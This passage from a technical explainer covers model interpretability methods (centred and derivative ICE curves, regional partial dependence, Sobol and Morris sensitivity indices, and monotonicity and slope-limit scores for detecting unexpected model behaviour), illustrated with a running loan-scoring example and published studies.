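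The curves are also hard to compare when they start at different heights. Centred ICE subtracts each curve's output at a reference value *x*\* and plots *f*(*t*, *c*ᵢ) − *f*(*x*\*, *c*ᵢ), so all the curves pass through zero at *x*\*. With a reference income of 20 thousand, the three applicants reach 0.25, 0.40 and 0.25 at 60 thousand, and the second clearly gains the most. In the Boston model, centring showed that the age of the homes could change the prediction by up to about 14% of the range of prices.

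Centring hides the actual scores. If the lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.50, that cut-off is at a different height for each centred curve. The gaps between centred curves also depend on the reference value. At 60 thousand, the gap between the first two applicants is 0.15 when the reference is 20 thousand but 0.20 when it is 30 thousand, because the first applicant's score is unusually high at 30 thousand. Goldstein and colleagues found the smallest or largest observed value the easiest reference to interpret. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) uses the centre of the input range instead.

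Derivative ICE plots the slope of each curve. If the feature does not interact with any other, all the curves have the same slope at each value of the feature, and the plot shows a single line. Where the lines spread out, there is an interaction. Goldstein and colleagues plot the standard deviation of the slopes underneath to make these regions easy to find. In the Boston model, the slopes were all near zero up to an age of about 60. Above that, some were positive and others negative.

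This plot is also the most direct check on monotonicity, since any slope below zero marks a fall. The first applicant's two dips, for example, appear as two negative slopes. But the reader has to add up slopes to learn how much the feature matters overall, and small wiggles in a curve can produce large slopes. Tree-based models are also a problem because their curves are stepped, so the slope is zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined. Goldstein and colleagues smooth each curve before taking its slope, but smoothing can erase a narrow dip.

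### Splitting the cases into groups

A regional method looks for groups of cases whose curves are alike and draws one average for each group. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, do this with a decision tree:

1. Subtract from each ICE curve its own mean, so that only differences in shape remain.
2. At each value of the feature, take the squared distance between each curve and the average curve, and add up all these distances.
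3. Try every way of splitting the cases in two by a threshold on one of the other features, and compute the same sum within each half.
4. Keep the split that gives the smallest total, then repeat within each half.

For *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, take two cases with *x*₂ = 1 and two with *x*₂ = −1, and plot *x*₁ at −1, 0 and 1. The first two curves are (−1, 0, 1), the other two are (1, 0, −1), and the average is (0, 0, 0). Each curve has a squared distance of 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 from the average, for a total of 8. Splitting the cases by *x*₂ groups identical curves together, so each curve matches its group's average and the total drops to 0. The method recovers both slopes and identifies *x*₂ as the feature that separates them, whereas an uncoloured ICE plot shows only the slopes.

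Herbinger and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which one feature interacted strongly with a second and weakly with a third. The tree split first on the feature with the strong interaction and then on the one with the weak interaction, and together the splits removed 97.5% of the spread between the curves. In a random forest trained on 891 Titanic passengers, the average predicted chance of survival fell with age up to about 20 and then levelled off. Within the groups, the model predicted a steep fall for men in the middle and lower classes, but a high chance at any age for women who had paid a high fare or travelled in the upper or middle class. These splits removed only 64% of the spread.

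A later version finds one set of groups for several features at once. In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) applied it to hourly bicycle rentals, using accumulated local effects, an alternative to partial dependence for correlated features. A single split between working days and other days removed 88% of the spread. On working days the model predicted peaks at rush hour and fewer rentals around midday and in the afternoon, and on other days the opposite.

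They also trained a model to reproduce risk ratings from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. On average, the model's predicted risk was only slightly higher for African-American than for white defendants. They then split the 3,373 defendants into four groups by age and number of previous crimes. The gap was larger among older defendants with more previous crimes and younger defendants with fewer, and small in the other two groups. Someone who had checked only the average might have dismissed the gap as minor. These results are for their model, and COMPAS itself may behave differently.

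More groups mean more curves to read. For a spam filter with 57 features, 12 remained after those without notable interactions were filtered out, and the method divided the emails into five groups. That makes 60 curves, more than the 57 plain averages, although each represents its group better. Stopping the splitting earlier gives fewer groups but leaves more variation within each. The method can also choose the wrong groups. In one simulation with a neural network and two highly correlated features, the version based on partial dependence split on the wrong feature in 30% of the runs.

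Each regional curve is still an average, and the method favours splits that reduce the total spread. A narrow dip in the curves of a few applicants adds very little to that total, so the tree is unlikely to separate them. Regional plots are therefore good for finding large groups that the model treats differently, but they will often miss the rare applicant who would lose a loan by earning more.

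### Setting a value or shifting it

Inouye and colleagues write partial dependence in two ways in their 2020 paper. One sets the feature to *t* in every case, as Friedman did. The other, used where they introduce paths that change several features, is E[*f*(*x* + *te*ᵢ)], which adds *t* to each case's own value of that feature.

For a single anchor point, setting a feature to a value and adding an amount to it give the same curve with different labels. If the applicant earns 40 thousand, setting the income to 50 thousand and adding 10 thousand to it produce the same application. Most of the paper's experiments use one anchor point at a time, so the difference does not affect them. It matters for averages because the cases start from different values.

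Take *f* = *x*² and three cases with *x* = 1, 2 and 3. At *t* = 1, Friedman's version sets all three values to 1, so the average output is 1. Adding 1 to each original value instead gives 2, 3 and 4, whose squares (4, 9 and 16) average 9.67.

| *t* | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case set to *t* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| *t* added to every case | 1.67 | 4.67 | 9.67 | 16.67 | 25.67 |

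The formulas are *t*² for setting and (*t* + 2)² + 2/3 for shifting. Moving the second curve two units to the right, to account for the mean of the cases, would remove most of the difference. But no relabelling of the horizontal axis can make the curves match, because their minimum values are 0 and 2/3.

For other functions, the two averages differ even in shape. Suppose the output is 0 when *x* is below 2 and 1 otherwise. Setting every case to *t* gives a single jump at *t* = 2. Adding *t* to each case instead makes the cases that start at 3, 2 and 1 cross the threshold at *t* = −1, 0 and 1 respectively, so the average rises in three steps of one third. Interactions cannot explain the difference, because there is only one feature. Similarly, if every loan applicant's score dipped between 43 and 45 thousand, Friedman's average would show the dip at full depth. The shifted average would spread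 it out, because applicants with different incomes would reach it at different values of *t*.

Setting gives the average score if everyone earned 50 thousand. Shifting gives the average score if everyone earned ten thousand more than they do now, so it is the natural choice for studying a pay rise, or for turning each photograph in a set 30 degrees from its starting angle.

Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) build on the shifted version in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*. Their forward marginal effect is the change in one case's output when a feature increases by a fixed step *h*, or *f*(*x* + *h*) − *f*(*x*). For the three squares and a step of 1, the effects are 3, 5 and 7. Their average, 5, is also the rise in the shifted curve from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1. Scholbeck and colleagues advise against reporting only this average for a non-linear model, and suggest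 using a tree to find groups of cases with similar effects. The effect also doesn't show how the output changes within the step. If the output falls and then recovers, the effect can be zero, so they add a measure of how closely the output follows a straight line between the two ends.

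## How do the curves relate to sensitivity analysis?

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how variation in a system's inputs produces variation in its outputs. Engineers and environmental scientists developed much of it for computer simulations, but most of the methods need only a function to query, so they also work on trained models. *The future of sensitivity analysis* defines the field broadly enough to include diagnostic curves. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) defines it more narrowly, as dividing the uncertainty in the output among the uncertain inputs. This usually gives one or two numbers per input, and several of these measures are summaries of ICE curves.

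### From one slope to many

The simplest measure is the derivative ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, which is the slope of the ICE curve for input *i* at the anchor point. It is cheap to compute but describes only the immediate surroundings of that point. The Ishigami function, a standard test case, shows how misleading this can be:

*f* = sin *x*₁ + 7 sin² *x*₂ + 0.1 *x*₃⁴ sin *x*₁

The three inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between −π and π, and the output ranges from about −10.7 to 17.7. At the centre, where all three inputs are 0, the slopes are 1, 0 and 0. Changing *x*₂ alone can change the output by 7, so it would be wrong to conclude from these slopes that only *x*₁ matters.

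A common alternative is to move each input in turn to its minimum and maximum while the others stay at their central values. This does even worse on this function. The output is 0 at the centre and after each of the six moves, so an analyst would conclude that no input has any effect. Full curves through the centre are better, since they show a sine wave for *x*₁ and two humps for *x*₂. But the curve for *x*₃ is flat, because the only term containing *x*₃ is multiplied by sin *x*₁, which is 0 at the centre.

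Morris screening, which Max Morris introduced in 1991, repeats the one-at-a-time step from many random starting points. Each step gives an elementary effect, [*f*(*x* + *δe*ᵢ) − *f*(*x*)]/*δ*, where *δ* is the step size and *e*ᵢ is the direction of input *i*. For the three loan applicants in the previous section, raising the income from 30 to 40 thousand changes the score by −0.05, +0.10 and +0.10. The average change is 0.05, but the average absolute change is 0.083. Analysts usually report the standard deviation of the effects and their average absolute value, which keeps opposite effects from canceling.

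A large standard deviation means that the input's effect differs from place to place. This can happen because the input interacts with others or because its curve bends. ICE curves distinguish these two causes, which single steps do not, because a bend alone gives every case a curve of the same shape. However, screening needs fewer queries. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) suggest about five repetitions. With 20 inputs, five repetitions take 105 queries, compared with 2,000 for ICE curves of 20 points each from the same five anchors.

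### Splitting the variance

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, measure how much of the output's variance each input accounts for. The variance is the average squared distance of the output from its mean. To divide it up, we first write the function as a sum of pieces:

*f* = *f*₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) + …

Here *f*₀ is the mean output, and *f*ᵢ is how much the mean changes once we know *x*ᵢ. The piece *f*ᵢⱼ is what *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ add jointly beyond their separate pieces, and further pieces cover groups of three or more inputs. Every piece after *f*₀ averages to zero. If the inputs are independent, the pieces are also uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output.

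For the Ishigami function, sin *x*₁ averages 0, sin² *x*₂ averages 1/2, and 0.1*x*₃⁴ averages π⁴/50, or about 1.95. The mean output is therefore 3.5, and the other pieces are as follows.

| Piece | Formula | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ alone | 2.95 sin *x*₁ | 4.35 | 0.314 |
| *x*₂ alone | 7 sin² *x*₂ − 3.5 | 6.13 | 0.442 |
| *x*₃ alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁ and *x*₃ jointly | (0.1*x*₃⁴ − 1.95) sin *x*₁ | 3.37 | 0.244 |

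The first-order index of an input is the share of the variance that comes from the piece containing that input alone. It is 0.31 for *x*₁, 0.44 for *x*₂ and 0 for *x*₃, which matches the values in *Calculations of Sobol indices for the Gaussian process metamodel* (2008). The total index adds up the shares of all the pieces that involve the input, so it is 0.56 for *x*₁, 0.44 for *x*₂ and 0.24 for *x*₃. The first-order indices sum to 0.76 because they leave out the joint piece, and the total indices sum to 1.24 because they count it twice.

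*Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (Mohammadi, Challenor and Prieur, 2022) explains that the two indices suit different decisions. The first-order index is the fraction by which the variance would fall, on average, if we learned the input's value, so it shows which input is most worth measuring. The total index shows which inputs we can safely fix. Fixing *x*₃ because its first-order index is 0 would remove its interaction with *x*₁, which accounts for about a quarter of the variance.

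### Getting the indices from the curves

When the inputs are independent, the partial dependence at *t* equals the mean output among cases whose input *i* has the value *t*, which is *f*₀ + *f*ᵢ(*t*). Bastian and Rabitz (2018), in *High Dimensional Model Representation as a Glass Box in Supervised Machine Learning*, state the same link for partial dependence with the mean output subtracted. It follows that

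first-order index = variance of the partial dependence curve / variance of the output.

The variance of the curve has to weight common values of the feature more than rare ones. If most incomes are between 30 and 50 thousand, weighting all points equally on an evenly spaced grid from 10 to 100 thousand gives the wrong variance.

For *x*₃ in the Ishigami function, the partial dependence curve is flat at 3.5, so the first-order index is 0. The ICE curves are far from flat, but they cancel in the average. With *x*₂ = 0 and *x*₁ = π/2, the output rises from 1 at *x*₃ = 0 to 10.7 at both ends of the range, while with *x*₁ = −π/2 it falls from −1 to −10.7.

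The total index also comes from the ICE curves. We take the variance of each curve, average these variances over the cases, and divide by the variance of the output, following a formula from Mohammadi and colleagues. The variance of an ICE curve for *x*₃ is 6.75 sin² *x*₁, which averages 3.37. Dividing by the output variance of 13.84 gives a total index of 0.24.

The total index minus the first-order index measures how much the ICE curves differ in shape. If we subtract each curve's own mean, this difference equals the average squared distance between the curves and their average, divided by the output's variance. Herbinger and colleagues reduce the same distance by using trees to split cases into groups.

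The link can also expose mistakes. Mohammadi and colleagues test two software packages on the function 3*x*₁² + *x*₂*x*₃ − 2*x*₄, with inputs between 0 and 1. They list the exact first-order index of *x*₂ as 0, which treats the product *x*₂*x*₃ as pure interaction, but the correct value is 0.018. Because *x*₃ averages 1/2, the partial dependence curve for *x*₂ is a line with a slope of 1/2. The curve's variance is 1/48 and the output's variance is 1.18, which gives an index of 0.018. Both packages also estimated 0.018, so the error is in the table of exact values.

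A Sobol index does not describe the shape of a curve. The partial dependence of *x*₂ in the Ishigami function rises from 0 to 7 and falls back to 0 twice. Replacing 7 sin² *x*₂ with the straight line 1.36*x*₂ would make the curve monotonic but leave the variance and every Sobol index unchanged. A falling line, −1.36*x*₂, would also give the same indices. A lender who knew only the index for income could not tell whether the model's predictions rose or fell with income. Palar and colleagues recommend combining the indices with plots for this reason.

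The ranking of the inputs also depends on the measure. *Global sensitivity analysis using derivative-based sparse Poincaré chaos expansions* (2021) describes an index that averages the squared derivative over the whole input space. For the Ishigami function, this index is 7.7 for *x*₁, 24.5 for *x*₂ and 11.0 for *x*₃. It ranks *x*₁ last, although *x*₁ has the highest total index, because it measures the steepness of the curves rather than their overall variation.

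### A measure based on ICE curves

*Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (Palar, Saves and others, December 2025) proposes a measure that uses the standard deviation of each ICE curve instead of its variance. The average of these standard deviations over all cases measures the input's importance, and their spread indicates interactions. Both are in the same units as the output, which makes them easier to interpret than shares of variance. A third number measures how much the correlation between each ICE curve and the partial dependence curve varies from case to case.

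The first test used a function from Goldstein and colleagues, *y* = 0.2*x*₁ − 5*x*₂ + 10*x*₂*s*, where *s* is 1 if *x*₃ is positive and 0 otherwise. All inputs run from −1 to 1, so the slope for *x*₂ is −5 in half the cases and 5 in the other half.

| | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the partial dependence curve | 0.116 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Average standard deviation of the ICE curves | 0.116 | 2.908 | 2.505 |
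| Spread of those standard deviations | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.449 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

Partial dependence makes the least important input look the most important. The new measure and the total index both correct this, but they rank *x*₂ and *x*₃ differently. Palar and colleagues attribute this to a difference between conditional behaviour and contributions to variance, but simple arithmetic also explains it. The total index is the average of the squared standard deviations divided by the variance of the output. That average equals the square of the mean standard deviation plus the square of the standard deviations' spread, which comes to 8.5 for *x*₂ and 8.4 for *x*₃. A reader can therefore calculate the total index from the two new numbers and the output's variance.

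Palar and colleagues also say that there is no interaction if the first two rows of the table are equal, but the Ishigami function is a counterexample. Its ICE curves for *x*₁ are all sine waves, with heights that depend on *x*₃ but are always positive, so nothing cancels and both values are 2.08. Only the spread of 1.84 reveals the interaction. For *x*₂ in the table, there is no spread but a large gap between the first two rows, so an analyst needs to check both the spread and the gap.

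The ICE measure made little difference in the other tests. On a five-input function with one interaction, it ranked the inputs in essentially the same order as the Sobol indices. The two engineering tests used polynomials fitted to simulations of the load on a wind turbine's tower and the drag on 510 aerofoils at 13 angles. In both, the ICE measure and partial dependence agreed on the most important inputs.

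The correlations were more informative. For one coefficient describing the lower surface of the aerofoil, they varied widely from case to case. The ICE curves showed that raising this coefficient increased drag at positive angles but reduced it at lower ones. The new numbers therefore seem more useful for choosing which ICE curves to look at than for ranking inputs. Computing them takes as many queries as drawing the ICE plots, so an analyst who has already drawn the plots needs no further queries.

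### The ball inside the cube

Saltelli and Annoni made a geometric argument against changing one input at a time in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). If the input space is a cube and the anchor point is its centre, single-feature paths run from the centre to the middle of each face, so they stay within the ball that just touches the faces. This ball fills a smaller fraction of the cube as the number of inputs grows.

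| Number of inputs | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the cube inside the ball | 79% | 52% | 16% | 0.25% | 0.0000025% |

Even these figures overstate how much of the input space the paths cover, because the paths form only a thin cross inside the ball. In the 2019 version of their review, Saltelli and colleagues report that 42% of the highly cited papers they examined failed to explore the input space properly.

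Volume is a poor measure of how much an analyst has learned, though. Like the cross, a million separate points have no volume, so by this standard every finite experiment leaves the whole cube unexplored. A better test is whether the known outputs let us work out the others. In a model without interactions, the full curves through a single anchor point are enough, since we can add up the changes along each curve to get the output anywhere in the cube. Saltelli and colleagues make an exception only for linear models, which is right if each input moves only to its two extremes, but full curves also capture nonlinear effects.

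When a model has interactions, the sum of its curves can be far from its output. For the Ishigami function, the three curves through the centre add up to sin *x*₁ + 7 sin² *x*₂. At *x*₁ = π/2, *x*₂ = 0 and *x*₃ = π, this sum is 1, but the function's output is 10.7. The objection is therefore strongest for models with interactions, and we cannot tell from a single cross whether a model has any.

### More anchor points

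The most direct reply is to draw the cross in many places. *From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis* (2011) calls this a radial design. The analyst picks a random starting point, changes each input once, returning to the starting point each time, and then repeats this from other random points. One-at-a-time analysis is a radial design with only one starting point. Saltelli and colleagues accept Morris screening as a global method because it also takes its steps from many places.

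We can estimate the total index from such a design. If we pick two random points on an ICE curve, half the squared difference between their outputs equals, on average, the variance of that curve. Averaging this over many anchor points and dividing by the variance of the output gives the total index. The result includes all of that input's interactions, even though each query moves only one input. An analyst can start with a few anchor points for screening and add more for a precise estimate.

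Reusing queries reduces the total number needed. With 20 inputs and 1,000 comparisons for each, separate pairs of points take 40,000 queries. A radial design takes 21,000 because the 20 comparisons at each anchor share a starting point. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (2020) also considers "winding stairs", in which each new point changes one input of the previous point. This takes about 20,000 queries.

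Tracing full curves leaves fewer queries for new anchor points. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) gives the number of queries needed for a "star", a set of evenly sampled curves through one anchor, one for each input. With 20 inputs and steps of a tenth of the range, a star takes 181 queries. A radial design with 1,000 anchors takes 21,000 queries, which would be enough for only 116 stars. Stars show the shapes of the curves but cover less of the space than the radial design.

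The number of anchors needed depends on how rare the problem is. Suppose the income curve dips only for applicants who are in the top fifth on three other features. If the features are independent, these are 0.8% of applicants. A random sample of 100 anchors has a 55% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 500 has a 98% chance. If the dip requires five such features, it affects only 0.032% of applicants, and the chance with 500 anchors falls to 15%.

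### Oblique paths

Paths that change several features at once can leave the ball and reach the corners of the cube. In the Ishigami function, if *x*₁ and *x*₃ both equal *t* and *x*₂ stays at 0, the output is sin *t* + 0.1*t*⁴ sin *t*, which reaches 2.9 near *t* = 2.5. The single-feature curves through the same centre would predict at most 1, so the oblique path reveals an interaction that they miss. Its peak is still well below the 10.7 that the function reaches when *x*₁ is π/2 and *x*₃ is π.

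There are also too many oblique paths to try all of them. A cube in 10 dimensions has 512 diagonals between opposite corners, and one in 20 dimensions has 524,288. If a path may change at most three numeric features, as in the method of Inouye and colleagues, at least 17 of 20 stay at their anchor values. Oblique paths are therefore useful for finding interactions near an anchor, but they don't replace additional anchors.

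A single income curve that falls refutes the claim that extra income never lowers anyone's score, however little of the cube the analyst has seen. The coverage objection matters more for the claim that such falls are rare, which takes many anchors to support. If the curves of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants show no fall at the incomes tested, the analyst can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all applicants have a curve that falls at those incomes.

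## When does a curve count as unexpected?

A curve is unexpected only if it departs from a stated expectation, such as the lender's that extra income never hurts an applicant. A curve score expresses the size of that departure as a number, so that a computer can compare thousands of curves. Inouye and colleagues define two classes of score. One measures how far the curve is from the output of a second model, and the other how far it is from the nearest curve with a desired property, such as never falling.

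### Distance from a contrast model

If *g* is the contrast model, the score is

score = ∫₀¹ loss(*f*(*p*(*t*)), *g*(*p*(*t*))) d*t*

The loss measures the gap between two outputs, such as their squared or absolute difference. Because *t* runs from 0 to 1, the score is the average loss along the path. We can estimate it by querying the model at evenly spaced points and taking the mean of the losses.

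The simplest contrast model always returns the output at the anchor point. For the loan applicant this is 0.30, and the score, its mean squared difference from the five outputs on the curve, is 0.015. If the constant is instead the curve's mean, 0.36, the score is the curve's variance, 0.0114. The first score is larger by (0.36 − 0.30)², so it is also higher for curves on which the applicant's present output is far from the mean. Both versions assume that the output doesn't change along the curve, which is a reasonable expectation for something like an application's reference number but not for income.

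It is more informative to compare the model with one that people already trust. An organization might have a linear model whose coefficients experts have each checked, and want to know where a proposed replacement differs from it most. Suppose the old model gives our applicant 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45. The mean squared difference is 0.0035, and more than half of it comes from the gap of 0.10 at 50 thousand. At 60 thousand the models agree exactly, although the new model's score has just fallen there. The mean squared difference also doesn't show which model is right, and an organization that replaces a model presumably wants some differences. Comparing a random forest with a neural network has the same limitation, since they may agree only because both have learned the same mistake.

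The contrast model can also be a local explanation, such as the straight line that LIME fits near one case. Inouye and colleagues tested a similar explanation, based on the model's slope at the anchor, on a German loan application. It followed the model well for loans longer than 46 months but could be far off for shorter ones. A local explanation is only meant to hold near its anchor, so a high score along a long path doesn't refute it. The plot shows how far from the anchor a reader can rely on the explanation.

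Finally, *g* can be the same model with one input changed. Inouye and colleagues trained a model on North Carolina data from 1978 and 1980 to predict whether released prisoners would reoffend, then compared its output for each person with its output when only that person's race was changed. The gap between the two outputs varied with time served and changed sign. A squared loss detects such a gap, but in a plain average the positive and negative differences could cancel. They present this as a simple check, not a formal test of fairness, partly because it ignores any relationship between race and the other features.

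### Distance from the nearest acceptable curve

The second class of score needs no contrast model. The analyst names a set *H* of acceptable curves, and the score is the distance to the closest one:

score = min over *h* in *H* of ∫₀¹ loss(*f*(*p*(*t*)), *h*(*t*)) d*t*

Any curve in *H* scores zero. If *H* is the set of constant curves and the loss is squared, the closest one is the mean, so the score is again the variance. If *H* is the set of straight lines, the score is the error remaining after an ordinary least-squares fit. This is useful when someone proposes replacing the model with a linear formula.

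If *H* contains all curves that never fall, finding the closest one is called isotonic regression. The usual algorithm, which Oron and Flournoy (2017), in *Centered Isotonic Regression*, describe step by step, moves along the values and averages neighbours that are in the wrong order. For the loan scores it works as follows:

1. Keep 0.20, since the next value, 0.35, is higher.
2. The third value, 0.30, is below 0.35, so replace both with their average, 0.325.
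3. Keep 0.50 for now, since it is above 0.325.
4. The last value, 0.45, is below 0.50, so replace both with 0.475.

| Income (thousands) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Closest rising curve | 0.20 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0.000625 | 0.000625 | 0.000625 | 0.000625 |

The squared errors add up to 0.0025, and their mean is 0.0005. The square root of the mean, about 0.022, is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the score.

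Sometimes a group's average is still out of order with a neighbour, and the algorithm has to add that neighbour to the group. If the score at 50 thousand were 0.25, it would be below the 0.325 from step 2, and the algorithm would replace all three values with their average, 0.30. *Adaptive Monotone Shrinkage for Regression* (2015) describes the reverse version, for curves that should never rise, and notes that a careful implementation takes time proportional to the number of points.

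Oron and Flournoy use isotonic regression for drug trials, where a dip in the response at a higher dose may be due to chance and the fitted curve is a better estimate of the true response. A dip in a diagnostic curve is a real property of the model, and the fit is used only to measure it.

They also point out that the algorithm doesn't use the spacing of the doses. This matters when a curve's queries are unevenly spaced. If an analyst adds ten queries inside a dip to see it better, the summed error goes up even though the model hasn't changed. Weighting each point by the share of the path it represents fixes this.

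For monotonicity, Inouye and colleagues define the set *H* as all monotonic functions, both rising and falling. That is sensible if nobody knows which way the curve should go. The analyst then fits a rising curve and a falling curve and keeps the smaller error. The closest falling curve to the loan scores is a flat line at 0.36 with a summed error of 0.057, so the score stays at 0.0025. But if the direction is known, testing both is a mistake, because a model whose score fell steadily as income rose would pass.

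### Limiting the slope

Another common expectation is that a small change in the input shouldn't change the output much. We can write this as a limit *K* on the slope, known as a Lipschitz bound:

|*f*(*p*(*t*₂)) − *f*(*p*(*t*₁))| ≤ *K* |*t*₂ − *t*₁| for all *t*₁ and *t*₂

To find the closest curve that obeys the limit, Inouye and colleagues treat the height of the first point and the slope of each segment as unknowns. They then minimize the squared error while keeping every slope between −*K* and *K*.

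With *K* = 0.4, the fit to the loan curve can change by at most 0.10 per step, because each step is a quarter of the path. The curve's rises of 0.15 and 0.20 exceed this limit, but its two dips do not. The closest allowed curve is 0.225, 0.325, 0.35, 0.45, 0.45, with a summed error of 0.00625.

The same limit is stricter on a longer path, because every path is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On a path from 20 to 60 thousand, *K* = 0.4 allows a change of 0.01 per thousand of income. On a path from 10 to 100 thousand it allows only 0.0044 per thousand, so the same model could pass on the short path and fail on the long one. Inouye and colleagues use a limit of 5 in one example, which allows an output between 0 and 1 to cross its whole range in a fifth of the path. Setting the limit in ordinary units and multiplying by the length of the path is safer. A limit of 0.01 per thousand gives *K* = 0.9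 for the longer path.

A steep curve is often not a fault either, since some outcomes really do change abruptly. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) looked for places where a small change in the input changed the predicted class. They counted such a change as expected if nearby training cases also belonged to different classes. For one of their models, 389 of the 392 changes were expected. For another, only 35 of 258 were expected, and 86 had no nearby training cases to compare.

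### What each score rewards

The table gives the summed squared error of four curves under five expectations. The steep curve is 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90. The wiggle is 0.40, 0.41, 0.40, 0.41, 0.40. The steady fall is 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30.

| | Constant | Straight line | Never falls | Never falls or never rises | At most 0.10 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan curve | 0.057 | 0.015 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.00625 |
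| Steep curve | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Wiggle | 0.00012 | 0.00012 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Steady fall | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |

The steep curve has by far the highest variance, although the lender wants a steady rise with income. Inouye and colleagues describe sorting ICE plots by variance or range as the usual practice, but the curves at the top of such a list will mostly be for features that everybody already knew were important.

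The monotonicity score ranks the wiggle above the steep curve, although a change of 0.01 would hardly matter to anyone. If every other curve of the model is monotonic, a search for the least monotonic curve will return the wiggle. Dividing the score by the variance to make curves comparable makes this worse, because the ratio is 4% for the loan curve and 83% for the wiggle. It is better to leave the score in the units of the output and look at the plot, which shows the size of the wiggle clearly if the vertical axis covers a sensible range.

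Averaging along the path also gives more weight to wide departures than to narrow ones. A drop of 0.30 over 2% of the path adds 0.0018 to a mean squared error, while a gap of 0.05 along the whole path adds 0.0025, even though the narrow drop could easily be the more serious fault.

Chandra and colleagues instead propose a score that is higher for narrow dips and spikes. They define a glitch by three inputs that differ only in one feature, where the middle input's output is either lower than both others or higher than both. The glitch's magnitude is the smaller of the two changes in output divided by the distance between the outer inputs. The loan scores at 30, 40 and 50 thousand are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.50, so the magnitude is 0.05/20 = 0.0025 per thousand. If the output fell by 0.05 and recovered within two thousand, the magnitude would be ten times as large. Limiting the slope also limits glitches,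 because the fall and the recovery must both fit between the outer inputs, so the magnitude is at most half the steepest slope.

They found such a glitch in a model they had trained to detect breast cancer. As a measure of dents in the cells' outlines increased over a tiny range, the predicted likelihood of cancer dropped sharply and then rose again. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

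### Where to draw the line

Almost any flexible model will break an exact expectation somewhere, so the analyst also has to decide how large a departure matters. The strictest choice is to count departures of any size. *Talking Trees* (2025) uses an index that depends only on how many test cases have at least one fall in their ICE curve, so a fall of 0.0001 counts as much as one of 0.30.

Another option is to use only the order of the outputs. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses (1 − *ρ*)/2, where *ρ* is the rank correlation between position and output, and calls a violation strong if this exceeds 0.2. The loan scores have ranks 1, 3, 2, 5 and 4, so *ρ* is 0.8 and the result is 0.1. The curve's two dips would therefore not count as a strong violation, and the result would be the same whether each dip were 0.001 or 0.10 deep. This measure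 suits forecasts of very different quantities, which have no common unit, but it is a poor choice for loan scores because they share one.

When a model's output leads to a decision, the effect on that decision is usually the best guide to whether a curve counts as unexpected. The two loan dips each add 0.00125 to the monotonicity score, but only the second crosses the lender's cut-off of 0.50. The search by Chandra and colleagues accounts for this by requiring the predicted class to change and then change back. If a lender uses the model's output to set the interest rate, there is no single cut-off, and both dips would cost the applicant money.

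Comparing models does not require a threshold. Inouye and colleagues trained five kinds of model on the German loan data, all with an accuracy of about 62%, and plotted the least monotonic curve they could find for each. The curve for gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, was nearly monotonic, and the other four were far from it. That is a good reason to prefer gradient boosting among the five, although it could still be unacceptable.

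### Where expectations come from

The firmest expectations come from logic. A candidate who wins by at least 5% has also won by at least 1%, so winning by at least 5% can't be more probable. The number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest can't fall from one year to the next. A curve that breaks such a rule must be wrong somewhere, even if nobody knows the correct values.

Obeying the rule doesn't make a curve accurate, though. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to repair forecasts that broke rules of this kind, using forecasts from a system based on GPT-5.1. Moving the forecasts to the closest consistent set, much as isotonic regression does, removed all the violations and lowered the mean squared error by 2.8%. Asking a language model with no special training to reconcile them also removed all the violations but raised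 the error by 4.0%.

Most expectations come from knowledge of the field and are less certain. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) lists typical expectations for credit, such as the risk of default rising with debt relative to income and falling with a better credit rating. Koklev forced gradient-boosted models to follow these expectations on five sets of credit data and measured the effect on AUC, the chance that a model gives a random defaulter a higher risk than a random non-defaulter. With one of the three software libraries tested, AUC fell by an average of 0.9%. It fell by 8.6% when Koklev forced the same features to have the opposite effect, so the data support the expected directions overall.

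Support for the expected directions varied a lot between data sets. On one with 150,000 borrowers, imposing the expected directions reduced performance by 0.2%, while imposing the reversed ones reduced it by 21.2%. On Polish company accounts, where Koklev constrained 41 of the 64 features, the loss was only 1.6 times as large with the reversed directions as with the expected ones. Some of those 41 expectations may be wrong, or there may be too many constraints for the amount of data. On the German loan data, with only 300 test cases, neither loss was distinguishable from zero, so the test was inconclusive.

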